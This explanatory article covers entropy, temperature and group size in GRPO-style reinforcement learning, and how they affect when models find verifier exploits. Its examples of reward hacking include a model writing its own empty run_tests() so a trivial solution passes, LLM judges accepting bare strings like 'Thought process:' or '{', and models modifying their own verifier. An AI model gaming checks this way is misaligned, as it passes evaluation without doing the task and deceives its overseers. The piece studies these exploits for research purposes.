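# Entropy, sampling temperature and exploration bonuses in reasoning RL: effects on when models find exploits

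## What are policy entropy, sampling temperature and exploits in reasoning RL?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers can be checked automatically, mostly in mathematics and coding. The model receives a prompt, such as a competition problem with a known integer answer, and writes several complete responses, called rollouts. A verifier then accepts or rejects each rollout. In mathematics, the verifier may be a rule that compares the final answer with a reference answer, or a second language model acting as judge. In coding, it is usually a set of tests. In the simplest scheme, accepted rollouts receive a reward of 1 and rejected ones receive 0, and the training algorithm shifts the model's probabilities towards the accepted rollouts and away from the rejected ones. This stage includes no worked solutions, so the model can learn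 only from its own rollouts.

Variety is valuable because if the rollouts for a prompt are all alike, they all get the same reward and there is nothing to compare. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a robust learner should produce diverse attempts that cover the range of possible solutions, and shows that many common algorithms reduce this diversity during training. However, the range of possible attempts also includes responses that the verifier accepts by mistake.

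### From rewards to an update

A widely used algorithm for this kind of training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second model of comparable size to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without the second model. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt, with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and scores each one against the rest of its group:

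$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

This score is the rollout's advantage, and an accepted rollout gets a larger one when fewer rollouts in its group are accepted. If the verifier accepts one rollout in a group of eight, the mean reward is 0.125 and the population standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.125 \times 0.875} \approx 0.331$. The accepted rollout then gets $0.875/0.331 \approx +2.65$, and each of the seven rejected ones gets about −0.38. If the verifier accepts four of the eight, each accepted rollout gets +1, and if it accepts seven, each gets about +0.38.

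(Implementations differ slightly here. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, use the population standard deviation, as in the sum above. The formula that Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, give for a group of eight corresponds to the sample standard deviation, which turns +2.65 into +2.47.)

If all eight rollouts are rejected, or all eight accepted, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the group gives no signal about which rollout was better. Some recipes discard such groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for example, follows DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, and keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect response.

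The advantages then enter the objective that training maximizes. Write $n_i$ for the length of rollout $i$ in tokens (words or pieces of words), and $\rho_{i,t}$ for the probability of its $t$-th token under the model being updated, divided by the probability of the same token under the model that wrote it. With the sums running over the rollouts of a group and the tokens of each rollout, the objective is

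$$\mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\Big\}\right]$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ starts at 1. When the advantage is positive, raising the token's probability improves the objective only until the ratio reaches $1+\varepsilon$, and when it is negative, lowering the probability helps only until the ratio reaches $1-\varepsilon$. The last term penalizes drift from a fixed reference model. *DeepSeekMath* gave it a weight $\beta$ of 0.04. *Reasoning Curriculum* omits it expressly to encourage exploration, and Lyu and colleagues also omit it.

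This objective gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, whether the token was decisive or padding. The advantage depends only on which rollouts in the group the verifier accepts, so if it accepts just one of eight, that rollout gets +2.65 whether it solved the problem or exploited a flaw in the verifier.

### Entropy and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token it assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary, and token-level entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are:

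$$\mathcal{H}_t = -\sum_{j} p_j \log p_j$$

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. If only two tokens are possible, entropy is highest when the probabilities are 50/50, at $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ nats. At 99/1 it is $0.99 \times 0.010 + 0.01 \times 4.605 \approx 0.056$ nats. The model being trained is called the policy. *No Free Lunch* (2025) defines policy entropy as the average of this token-level entropy over the tokens of the model's own responses and over the training prompts. Entropy collapse is a fall in policy entropy towards zero during training, after which the rollouts for one prompt are nearly identical.

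However, because policy entropy is averaged over tokens, it can be low even when rollouts use different methods. Suppose a response has 100 tokens, of which 99 are certain and one is a 50/50 choice between two solution methods. The average entropy is about 0.007 nats per token, which looks like collapse, yet half the rollouts use each method. Petrenko and colleagues also define an entropy for the whole response, which is summed over tokens and would be 0.693 nats in this example.

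Sampling temperature acts at the moment a token is drawn. The model computes a raw score $z_j$, called a logit, for each possible token, and temperature $T$ divides the logits before they become probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{\exp(z_j/T)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k/T)}$$

At $T=1$, sampling uses the model's own distribution. Higher temperatures flatten it and lower ones sharpen it. A 99/1 split between two tokens becomes roughly 91/9 at $T=2$ and 99.86/0.14 at $T=0.7$, while a 50/50 split stays the same at any temperature. Temperature changes which rollouts are sampled, but the model's weights change only through the training that follows.

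Many set-ups add a second filter, top-p, which keeps the most likely tokens up to a total probability of $p$ and removes the rest. With top-p at 0.95, the 1% option in the example is never drawn, so temperature alone doesn't determine how much of the unlikely tail a run can reach. Two of the more detailed experiments on when models come to exploit a verifier drew their rollouts from quite different parts of the distribution. Lyu and colleagues sampled at temperature 1.0 with no top-p cut, while *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) sampled at 0.7 with top-p 0.95.

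### What counts as an exploit

An exploit is a response pattern that the verifier accepts although the intended task was not done. Deng and colleagues built a coding environment that contains one. The prompt contains a programming problem from the practice site LeetCode and a statement that the solution "will be evaluated by calling a function called run_tests()", but it doesn't include that function. The model can therefore write its own `run_tests()`, which the environment will run. A response earns 0.5 points if it compiles and 3 more if it passes either the real tests or this loophole check. A response with a solution that always returns 0 and a `run_tests()` that checks nothing therefore earns 3.5 points, the same as a correct solution.

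Deng and colleagues call a model-written test function harmful if it passes a placeholder solution, rejects the reference solution, or is strictly weaker than the real tests. They count a response with a harmful function as a hack even when the accompanying code is correct, because they read the function as a sign of intent. Under the narrower definition of an exploit, a correct solution with a weak test function is not an exploit, because the model did the task. Hacking rates from different studies can therefore differ just because the studies define hacking differently.

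In the mathematics case, the model exploits an LLM judge instead of a test function. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a model against Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which compared each response with a reference answer and replied YES or NO. The run collapsed into responses of fewer than 30 tokens, in which the model wrote only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept accepting them. Zhao and colleagues then tested such strings on a range of judges. On problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted "Thought process:" 87.8% of the time and a lone colon 86.6% of the time, while GPT-4o accepted "Thought process:" 22.3% of the time. In another run against a susceptible judge, cited in the survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026), 94.26% of outputs became "Thought Process:".

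Those judges are now old, and results for newer ones are mixed. Lyu and colleagues tested two judges released in 2026 on 471 problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted almost none of the 14 known strings they tried, except "Thought process:", which it accepted on 1.5% of the problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted an opening brace, "{", on 84.7%.

### Sampled, rewarded, widespread

When people say a model "finds" an exploit, they may mean any of at least three events, which can happen far apart in time.

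The earliest is the first time the model samples the exploit, which depends on how often the model writes such a response and how many rollouts the run draws. Before any training on exploits, the 1.5-billion-parameter model in the experiments of Lyu and colleagues produced an exploit from one of 14 families in 19 of 174,760 responses, or about one in 9,200. Their training runs drew 256 rollouts per step, so a run should sample one roughly every 36 steps. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* bases a safety argument on the same arithmetic: if exploits are many orders of magnitude too rare to be expected among all the completions of a run, the run is very unlikely to produce a model that hacks.

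After the model samples an exploit, the verifier has to accept it. A rejected exploit gets a negative advantage, or zero advantage if the rest of its group fails too. Lyu and colleagues planted exploit strings in fine-tuning data, so their models already wrote the strings fairly often when RL began. They then trained the models against a judge called xVerify, which accepted each string on at most 0.4% of problems, and exploitation never took hold. The delay between sampling an exploit and being rewarded for it can also occur within a single run. *Checking the Checkers* describes runs in which the model could modify its own verifier. Early attempts failed and the model retreated from them, but later attempts succeeded, most readily where legitimate reward was scarce.

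Even an accepted exploit is not reinforced if every other rollout in its group is also accepted, because its advantage is then zero.

The last event is onset, the training step at which exploitation passes a stated threshold. Researchers set this threshold differently. Deng and colleagues put onset at the first step where at least half of the sampled rollouts are hacks. Lyu and colleagues test the model every ten steps on 100 problems, sampling two responses to each. They put onset where the share of wrong but accepted responses from one exploit family has risen by at least five percentage points at two consecutive tests. Onset steps from the two studies are therefore not comparable.

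Onset may come long after the first reward. In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, each exploit that reached onset had first been rewarded in between 234 and 804 responses. A control run without planted exploits sampled exploit-family responses five times in 76,800 rollouts and never reached onset. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many variations of RL in which models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Deng and colleagues found that a model with a higher hacking rate before training could still take longer to reach their 50% threshold.

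This is why "more exploration" has no single obvious effect on exploits. Suppose an exploit is a single token, like the lone brace, that the model gives a probability of 1%, and one other token has the remaining 99%. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 makes the exploit about nine times as likely. Now suppose the exploit needs that same 1% token followed by a hundred others at 99% each, as a working piece of test-tampering code might. The same change in temperature lowers its probability from about 0.37% to about 0.0006%, because the model is more likely to get each of the hundred tokens wrong. Real runs use temperatures much closer to 1, but raising the temperature can still make an exploit either more or less likely.

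Group size also has opposing effects. Increasing it from 8 to 64 rollouts per prompt gives the model eight times as many chances per step to sample something rare. If only one rollout is accepted, its advantage is $\sqrt{G-1}$, which rises from 2.65 to 7.94. But the objective averages over the group, so that rollout's weight in the update falls from about 0.33 to about 0.12. The model should therefore find the exploit sooner but change less each time it does. In theory, the extra chances outweigh the smaller updates if nothing else in the group is accepted.

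Other settings act only when the model is updated, so they cannot change what the starting model samples in the first step. Loosening the upper clipping limit (clip-higher) or adding a term to the objective that rewards a more spread-out distribution (entropy regularization) might keep an unlikely exploit probable enough to be sampled later in training, when it would otherwise have disappeared. A looser limit could then let the exploit's probability grow faster once it is rewarded. An entropy term would work against any one pattern filling half of all rollouts, so it might delay onset if onset is defined by that threshold. An exploration bonus, which is extra reward for new or rare responses, could make failed exploit attempts more likely before the verifier has accepted any.

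All of this is deduced from how the settings work, and few experiments change one setting and measure when exploits emerge. It is still unclear whether the settings that keep a model's rollouts varied make exploits emerge earlier in practice, and if so, whether they do it by getting exploits sampled sooner, getting them rewarded sooner, or making them spread faster once the verifier has rewarded them.

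## Why does policy entropy fall during GRPO training?

Without countermeasures, policy entropy usually falls rapidly early in GRPO training. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the entropy of the open math model Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at about 0.25 nats per token, dropped sharply within the first 50 training steps and soon came close to zero. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in 11 open base models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, LLaMA and DeepSeek families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps and 94% in the first 800. Benchmark scores improved on almost the same schedule, with 76% of the gain by step 200 and over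 93% by step 800.

This timing matters for exploits because a nearly deterministic model seldom samples low-probability outputs. If the model hasn't sampled a rare exploit before its entropy falls close to zero, it may never do so.

### How one update changes entropy

Cui and colleagues explain the fall with a short derivation, which builds on earlier work by Liu. Take a single position in a response, where the model gives token $j$ the logit $z_j$ and the probability $p_j$, and suppose an update changes each logit by a small amount $\Delta z_j$. Differentiating the entropy with respect to one logit gives

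$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{H}}{\partial z_j} = -p_j\,(\log p_j + \mathcal{H})$$

The average of $\log p_j$ under the model's own distribution is $-\mathcal{H}$, so the bracket measures how far a token's log-probability lies above or below the average. Raising the logit of a token above the average lowers entropy, and raising the logit of a token below it increases entropy. Adding up the effects of all the logit changes gives a covariance:

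$$\Delta\mathcal{H} \approx -\sum_j p_j(\log p_j + \mathcal{H})\,\Delta z_j = -\text{Cov}(\log p_j,\ \Delta z_j)$$

The remaining step is to say how training changes the logits. Let $\eta$ be the step size and $A_j$ the advantage of token $j$, measured so that it averages to zero over the model's own choices. Under the plain policy gradient, $\Delta z_j = \eta\, p_j A_j$. Natural policy gradient, a variant that corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the output distribution, drops the factor $p_j$, which leaves the best-known form of the result:

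$$\Delta\mathcal{H} \approx -\eta\ \text{Cov}(\log p_j,\ A_j)$$

GRPO doesn't exactly match either of these. Cui and colleagues use the simpler form to design their remedies, reasoning that natural policy gradient and PPO-type algorithms both limit how far the distribution moves. The derivation also assumes that the logits at each position are independent parameters, but a real model shares its weights across positions.

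Suppose the model samples one of three tokens, A, B or C, from a distribution with an entropy of 0.802 nats. In one case, only responses that continue with A are rewarded, and in the other, only those that continue with C. The advantage in this example is the reward minus its expected value.

| Token | Probability | Log-probability minus its mean | Advantage if only A succeeds | Advantage if only C succeeds |
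|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | +0.445 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | −0.808 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | −1.501 | −0.7 | +0.9 |

If A succeeds, the covariance is $0.7(0.445)(0.3) + 0.2(-0.808)(-0.7) + 0.1(-1.501)(-0.7) \approx 0.312$. With a step size of 0.1, the formula predicts that entropy falls by 0.031 nats, and recalculating it from the new logits gives 0.032. If C succeeds, the covariance is −0.150 and entropy rises by 0.015. The plain policy gradient moves entropy in the same directions but by less, with a fall of 0.010 and a rise of 0.003. Its extra factor of $p_j$ shrinks the rise more than the fall because the rise depends mainly on C, which is rare.

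If training continues to reward only C, entropy rises until C has a probability of about 37%, and then falls. The calculation is the same whether C begins a correct solution or an exploit. So if the verifier starts to accept a rare exploit, entropy at the point where the exploit branches off from ordinary responses should rise at first and fall only once the exploit has become common.

In practice the covariance is mostly positive, because a pretrained model is more often right when it is confident. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave correct responses higher probabilities than incorrect ones before any RL. Cui and colleagues tracked the covariance while training Qwen2.5-7B, treating each whole response as one choice. The covariance started large and settled at a lower but still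 positive level, and its curve closely resembled that of the entropy loss. The covariance was also higher on easy prompts than on hard ones.

A later test covers less of the argument. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, compared successive checkpoints from 11 runs and put the measured logit changes into the covariance formula. The formula gave the right direction of entropy change in 42 of 44 cases, with a median error of 12.7% in its size. This confirms the calculus but leaves open whether advantages account for the logit changes. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes a case where reasoning from rewards and probabilities implies constant entropy, yet the measured entropy changed in a way that depended on clipping.

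### Why entropy-lowering updates win

Some tokens in a batch push entropy up and others push it down. Xu and colleagues call the balance between them entropy flow. For each token they estimate

$$\Delta\mathcal{H}_t \approx -\eta\ \mathbb{E}\big[A\,(1-p)^2\,(\log p + \mathcal{H}_t)\big]$$

where $p$ is the token's probability. The last bracket is the one from the derivation above, and the factor $(1-p)^2$ means that a nearly certain token contributes almost nothing. They then add up the entropy-lowering and entropy-raising tokens separately. In their GRPO run the total was strongly negative for the first 50 steps and approached zero as entropy levelled off. By itself this is bookkeeping, since falling entropy has to show up as a negative total, but it does allow researchers to see which tokens are responsible.

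*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) divides changes in token probability into four cases. Entropy falls when a common token gains probability or a rare one loses it, and rises when a common token loses probability or a rare one gains it. These opposing effects can nearly cancel. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues measured an average token covariance of 0.003, while the top half of tokens averaged 0.152. The bottom half must then have averaged about −0.146, almost offsetting the top half. Covariance was also very uneven across tokens, with the top 0.02% averaging 5.654.

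Sampling biases training towards lower entropy because most sampled tokens already have high probability. When a rollout has a positive advantage, training makes those tokens even more likely. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) finds that updates with positive advantages tend to reduce entropy, while updates with negative advantages tend to increase it. Jin and colleagues also identify positive-advantage tokens as the main drivers of entropy collapse.

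GRPO strengthens this effect because all the tokens of an accepted rollout share its positive advantage, including those that had no influence on the answer. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* that repeating such updates concentrates probability on whatever tokens happened to be sampled. Suppose a model starts half its solutions with "First" and half with "We", and neither is better. If three of four accepted rollouts start with "First", the update makes that word more likely. Later batches may favor "We", but as "First" becomes more common, fewer rollouts start with "We" and can reverse the change.

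#### Clipping and stale samples

The clipping limits apply to the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities. With the usual upper limit of 1.2, GRPO stops reinforcing a token that starts at 1% once it reaches 1.2%. A token that starts at 90% can never reach the limit, because that would require a probability of 108%. Upper clipping therefore mostly holds back rare tokens, whose gains raise entropy. Measurements by Xu and colleagues confirmed this, finding that tokens clipped at the upper limit tended to be entropy-raising and those clipped at the lower limit tended to be entropy-lowering.

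Zhou and colleagues emphasize a different asymmetry. Training keeps pushing up the tokens of an accepted rollout until they reach the upper limit, but it stops pushing down the tokens of a rejected one when they reach the lower limit. They think this helps to explain why probabilities drift upwards. The missing downward pushes are probably not the main reason entropy falls, though, because Jin and colleagues preserved more entropy by stopping those pushes sooner, when a token had lost only 12% of its probability instead of the usual 20%. Allowing it to lose 28% produced the worst collapse of all their clipping settings. This is probably because many of the tokens being pushed down are already rare, and pushing them further removes alternatives.

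Clipping can't be the root cause, because entropy still fell when Jin and colleagues removed it, though less than in most of their other runs. Raising only the upper clipping limit, as clip-higher does, did prevent collapse.

Another possible cause is the reuse of old samples. A training system often generates one large batch of rollouts, splits it into several parts and updates the model on each part in turn. By the last part, the model differs from the one that generated the rollouts. Jin and colleagues tried one, two and four updates per batch. More updates made entropy fall faster with standard clipping, and rise faster with a raised upper clipping limit, where it was already rising. Extra updates therefore amplify the existing trend in entropy. They also raised the training reward, but average scores on in-domain tests improved by less than one percentage point.

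Xu and colleagues compared eight updates per batch with one and saw entropy collapse almost identically. With one update, the model being trained is still the one that generated the rollouts, so every ratio is 1 and nothing is clipped. The learning rate may have affected the comparison, since in their main experiments it was 2.83 times as high for the single-update methods. These results suggest that clipping and old samples change how fast entropy falls, but that it falls because training rewards what the model already tends to do.

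The number and variety of training problems also affect entropy. Jin and colleagues built subsets of equal size, some from clusters of similar problems and some at random. The less varied subsets led to lower entropy in all but one comparison. Separately, smaller subsets led to lower entropy than larger ones.

Zhou and colleagues observed that the advantages of accepted rollouts shrink towards zero as accuracy rises, which partly explains why the fall in entropy slows down. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) also shows that low entropy goes with a small policy gradient. This makes collapse hard to reverse, since the learning signal weakens as the model becomes more certain.

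### Does the model trade entropy for a higher score?

Cui and colleagues fitted one equation to benchmark score $R$ and policy entropy across their mathematics and coding runs:

$$R = -a\,e^{\mathcal{H}} + b$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given model and dataset. As entropy falls to zero, $e^{\mathcal{H}}$ falls to 1 and the score approaches a ceiling of $b-a$. For a model that starts at 0.25 nats, $e^{\mathcal{H}}$ is 1.284, so the most it can gain is $0.284a$. On this view, the score rises only as entropy falls, so further training brings almost nothing once entropy is near zero.

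The equation predicts well in the setting it comes from. For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted the constants on the first 36 training steps and predicted the next 200 with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in math and 1.2 in coding. The fitted curve for Qwen2.5-7B was the same under GRPO and two other algorithms, and the constants changed smoothly with model size.

But in all of these runs entropy fell while scores rose, and both levelled off at about the same time. A smooth curve will fit such data whether or not one change causes the other. Testing for a causal link requires keeping entropy high and measuring the scores.

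Jin and colleagues did this by adding an entropy term and automatically adjusting its strength to keep entropy near its starting level. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems, kept improving and ended higher than in the run whose entropy collapsed. They also calculated rank correlations between entropy and average score during training, which would be close to −1 if the equation held everywhere. The correlation was −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, but 0.42 on AIME 2024, 0.09 on MATH500 (500 competition math problems) and 0.63 on a test of instruction following.

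Yu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with six versions of the GRPO objective, and found that the versions' ranking by final score didn't match their ranking by entropy. One version, GTPO, drove the 3B model's entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, but the model's MATH500 score still rose from 48.6% before training to 61.0%. Each run had only one seed, so small differences between objectives mean little. Petrenko and colleagues likewise found that all algorithms scored about the same on one of their benchmarks and peaked very early. They suspect that the base models were already overfitted to that benchmark.

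Cui and colleagues doubt that their relation is universal. When they deliberately changed the entropy level, they saw no relationship between that level and performance. The equation is best read as a forecast for runs without such intervention, and it doesn't show that entropy has to fall for a model to improve.

### When every rollout gets the same reward

The clearest way for low entropy to do harm is by making the rollouts in a group alike. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) describes how increasingly similar rollouts make the advantages less informative until training stagnates. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, put numbers on this. If each of $G$ rollouts succeeds independently with probability $p$, the expected variance of the rewards in the group is

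$$p(1-p)\,\frac{G-1}{G}$$

With eight rollouts, the expected variance of a binary reward within a group is 0.219 at a success rate of 50% and 0.017 at 2%. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a group with a single success still gives a strong signal. The signal is lost mainly in groups where every rollout fails. At a success rate of $p$, the probability of this is $(1-p)^8$, which exceeds one half when $p$ is below 0.083. At 2%, about 85% of groups provide no signal.

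Aphale and Liu studied a cause that precedes RL. Developers often begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates worked solutions, and then run RL from the checkpoint with the best score. Aphale and Liu fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 coding problems, saved checkpoints at 1.0 to 5.8 passes through the data, and trained each one with GRPO for 400 steps, with three seeds.

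The last fine-tuning checkpoint did worst in RL, though it's the one people would usually pick. More fine-tuning had raised the single-attempt success rate from 15.1% to 18.7% but lowered entropy from 0.227 to 0.120 nats. The best pass@10 (the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds) during GRPO was 0.806 for the first checkpoint and 0.481 for the last. In one seed, the last checkpoint's single-attempt success rate fell to 2% by step 200. Neither label smoothing, which softens the fine-tuning targets, nor a penalty for drifting from the reference model, which the main runs didn't have, rescued the last checkpoint.

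The effect is probably smaller than those figures suggest. They come from 20 samples per problem on 40 problems, and each is the highest point of a run. When Aphale and Liu used 128 samples per problem to evaluate the models after GRPO, the first checkpoint scored 0.597 and the last 0.553, and every Qwen checkpoint scored lower than it had before RL.

Their explanation also doesn't fully explain why the success rate fell. They propose that low entropy makes the rollouts nearly identical, which pushes the success rate towards zero and so removes the gradient. But a model that repeats itself should be right about as often as before, so something else has to lower the success rate, and the experiment doesn't isolate it. The loss of signal also wasn't permanent, since pass@10 in the collapsed seed recovered from 0.176 at step 200 to 0.331 at step 400.

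Results from a second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, show that low entropy alone isn't enough to cause failure. More fine-tuning reduced its entropy too, from 0.399 to 0.185 nats, yet its best pass@10 stayed between 0.86 and 0.89. Aphale and Liu attribute this to its success rate, which was at least 35% before RL and so far above the 8.3% threshold. That is plausible, but an average can mislead here. A fully deterministic model that always solves 35% of its problems and never solves the rest has a healthy average, and every one of its groups is uniform. (Their entropy figures also cover only the first token of each response, so they aren't measurements of policy entropy in the usual sense.)

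Groups can become uniform even without supervised overtraining. In one of Yu and colleagues' 7B runs, accuracy on MATH500 dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Responses had grown until they hit the length limit, so hardly any contained a final answer in the required format. Nearly all rollouts failed, so most updates carried no reward signal, and the run never recovered.

### Useful sharpening and harmful collapse

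Some loss of entropy is simply what learning looks like. Yu and colleagues make this precise by splitting the entropy of whole responses according to whether the verifier accepts them. With $Y$ for the response, $R$ for its reward and $p_+$ and $p_-$ for the chances of acceptance and rejection,

$$H(Y) = H(R) + p_+H(Y \mid R=1) + p_-H(Y \mid R=0)$$

If a model gives one correct response half the time and otherwise picks evenly among 100 wrong ones, its entropy is about 3.0 nats. If training raises the probability of the correct response to 95% and keeps the wrong ones equally likely, the entropy falls by 86%, to 0.43 nats, without the model losing any correct method.

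In all 12 models that Yu and colleagues compared, rejected responses had higher token entropy than accepted ones. The same was true among only the questions that had enough responses of both kinds (40 to 57 per model), although the difference was statistically clear for only 10 of the 12 models. Shifting probability from rejected to accepted responses therefore tends to lower entropy on its own.

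Entropy loss is more harmful when it narrows a model's range of correct methods. To measure this range, Yu and colleagues grouped sound solutions by their main strategy and calculated an effective number of strategies, the exponential of the entropy over those groups. Two strategies used equally often count as 2.0, and a 90/10 split counts as 1.38. All the trained models for which they report results had narrowed, keeping between 83.7% and 99.9% of their original effective number.

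Models with similar accuracy can differ in how many strategies they retain, as two of Yu and colleagues' 3B models show. EP-GRPO, a version of GRPO, reached 61.4% on MATH500 and retained 99.9% of its strategies. GTPO reached 61.0% but retained only 83.7%, and it solved fewer problems when allowed 64 attempts at each. Yu and colleagues reserve the term harmful collapse for cases like GTPO's, where the loss of strategies coincides with worse coverage over many attempts or worse results on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

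A model's confidence in its wrong answers is another useful sign. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO raised the probabilities of both correct and incorrect responses and narrowed the gap between them. The effect was stronger when they deliberately lowered entropy and weaker when they kept it high. When Zhou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they saw its confidence approach 100% for both correct and incorrect responses. Sampling a model in this state again will mostly produce the same mistakes.

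A response can be accepted without being correct, so Yu and colleagues also separate accepted responses with valid reasoning from those without it. Reward rises and entropy eventually falls whether a model settles on an exploit or a sound method, so neither curve shows which one it has settled on.

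## Does training narrow the set of solutions a model can reach?

Researchers usually use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is accepted, to measure which problems a model could still solve with enough attempts. Policy entropy doesn't measure this. Several studies find that after RL, a model solves more problems than before on the first attempt but fewer when it gets many attempts. If that is right, training makes some rare correct solutions too unlikely to sample in practice, and it might do the same to rare exploits.

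### How pass@k works

Drawing k responses once and checking whether any of them passes gives a noisy result. Researchers therefore draw a larger number $n$, count the $c$ responses that pass, and calculate how often a random selection of $k$ from the $n$ would include at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

They then average this over all problems. If one of eight responses passes, half of the possible sets of four include it, so the estimate of pass@4 is 0.5. Putting the observed success rate of 1/8 into $1-(1-p)^k$ is simpler and gives 0.41, but this method underestimates pass@k on average.

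Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose a benchmark has two problems and the base model solves each of them 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@64 is $1-0.95^{64}$, or about 96%. If the trained model solves one problem 60% of the time and never solves the other, its pass@1 is 30%, but its pass@64 is only about 50%, because more attempts don't help with the second problem. The base model has the higher pass@k from 14 attempts onward.

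### Evidence that RL narrows coverage

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that RL-trained models solved more math problems than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. Their main comparison covers LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, before and after GRPO training on the math datasets GSM8K and MATH. They used six math benchmarks, with up to 128 attempts per problem on the larger ones and 1,024 on the smallest. On Minerva, a set of science and math problems, the 32B base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. They found the same pattern in coding and visual reasoning.

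The trained models solved almost no problems that their starting models had not. On the 30 problems of AIME24, the 7B base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Of about 50 consecutive coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

Yue and colleagues also followed one GRPO run on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others:

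| Training step | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the test problems, the first 150 steps raised pass@1 by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by 0.8. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. Most of the narrowing therefore came after most of the useful learning, and a run that stopped at step 150 would barely have shown it. In a comparison of six algorithms that includes the step-150 GRPO model, three algorithms other than GRPO slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the test problems. DAPO had the lowest pass@256, at 67.0%, even though it uses clip-higher.

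Lower entropy explains only part of the narrowing. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched that of the base model. On the competition set AMC23, this meant raising it from 0.6 to 0.9. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. A higher temperature doesn't restore the particular responses that training has made less likely.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks at 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RL and right afterwards, judged only by its most likely answer. Before RL, the model solved all 29 within 64 samples. However, it solved them 23.5% of the time on a single sample, so this result is weak evidence about whether RL can reach rare solutions.

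### Does longer training expand coverage?

The main counterexamples come from NVIDIA. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on math, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They started from a distilled model, which had already learned to imitate the responses of the larger DeepSeek-R1. To counter entropy collapse, their recipe included an upper clipping limit of 1.4, a sampling temperature of 1.2, and a small penalty for drifting from a reference model, which they periodically replaced with a recent copy of the model in training. Single-attempt scores rose by 14.7 points in math, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 in logic puzzles. Some of the puzzle gain came from fixing the answer format, which the starting model got wrong even on easy puzzles. The paper also doesn't report pass@k for larger k, so we can't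 tell from its scores whether the trained model solves any problems that the starting model couldn't solve in many attempts.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with that project, tested two models from the same series with up to 8,192 attempts per math problem and compared each with its starting model question by question. Out of 3,404 questions, the later model solved 48 that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Some of these changes are due to chance, since a model may find a very rare solution in one test and miss it in another, but chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses.

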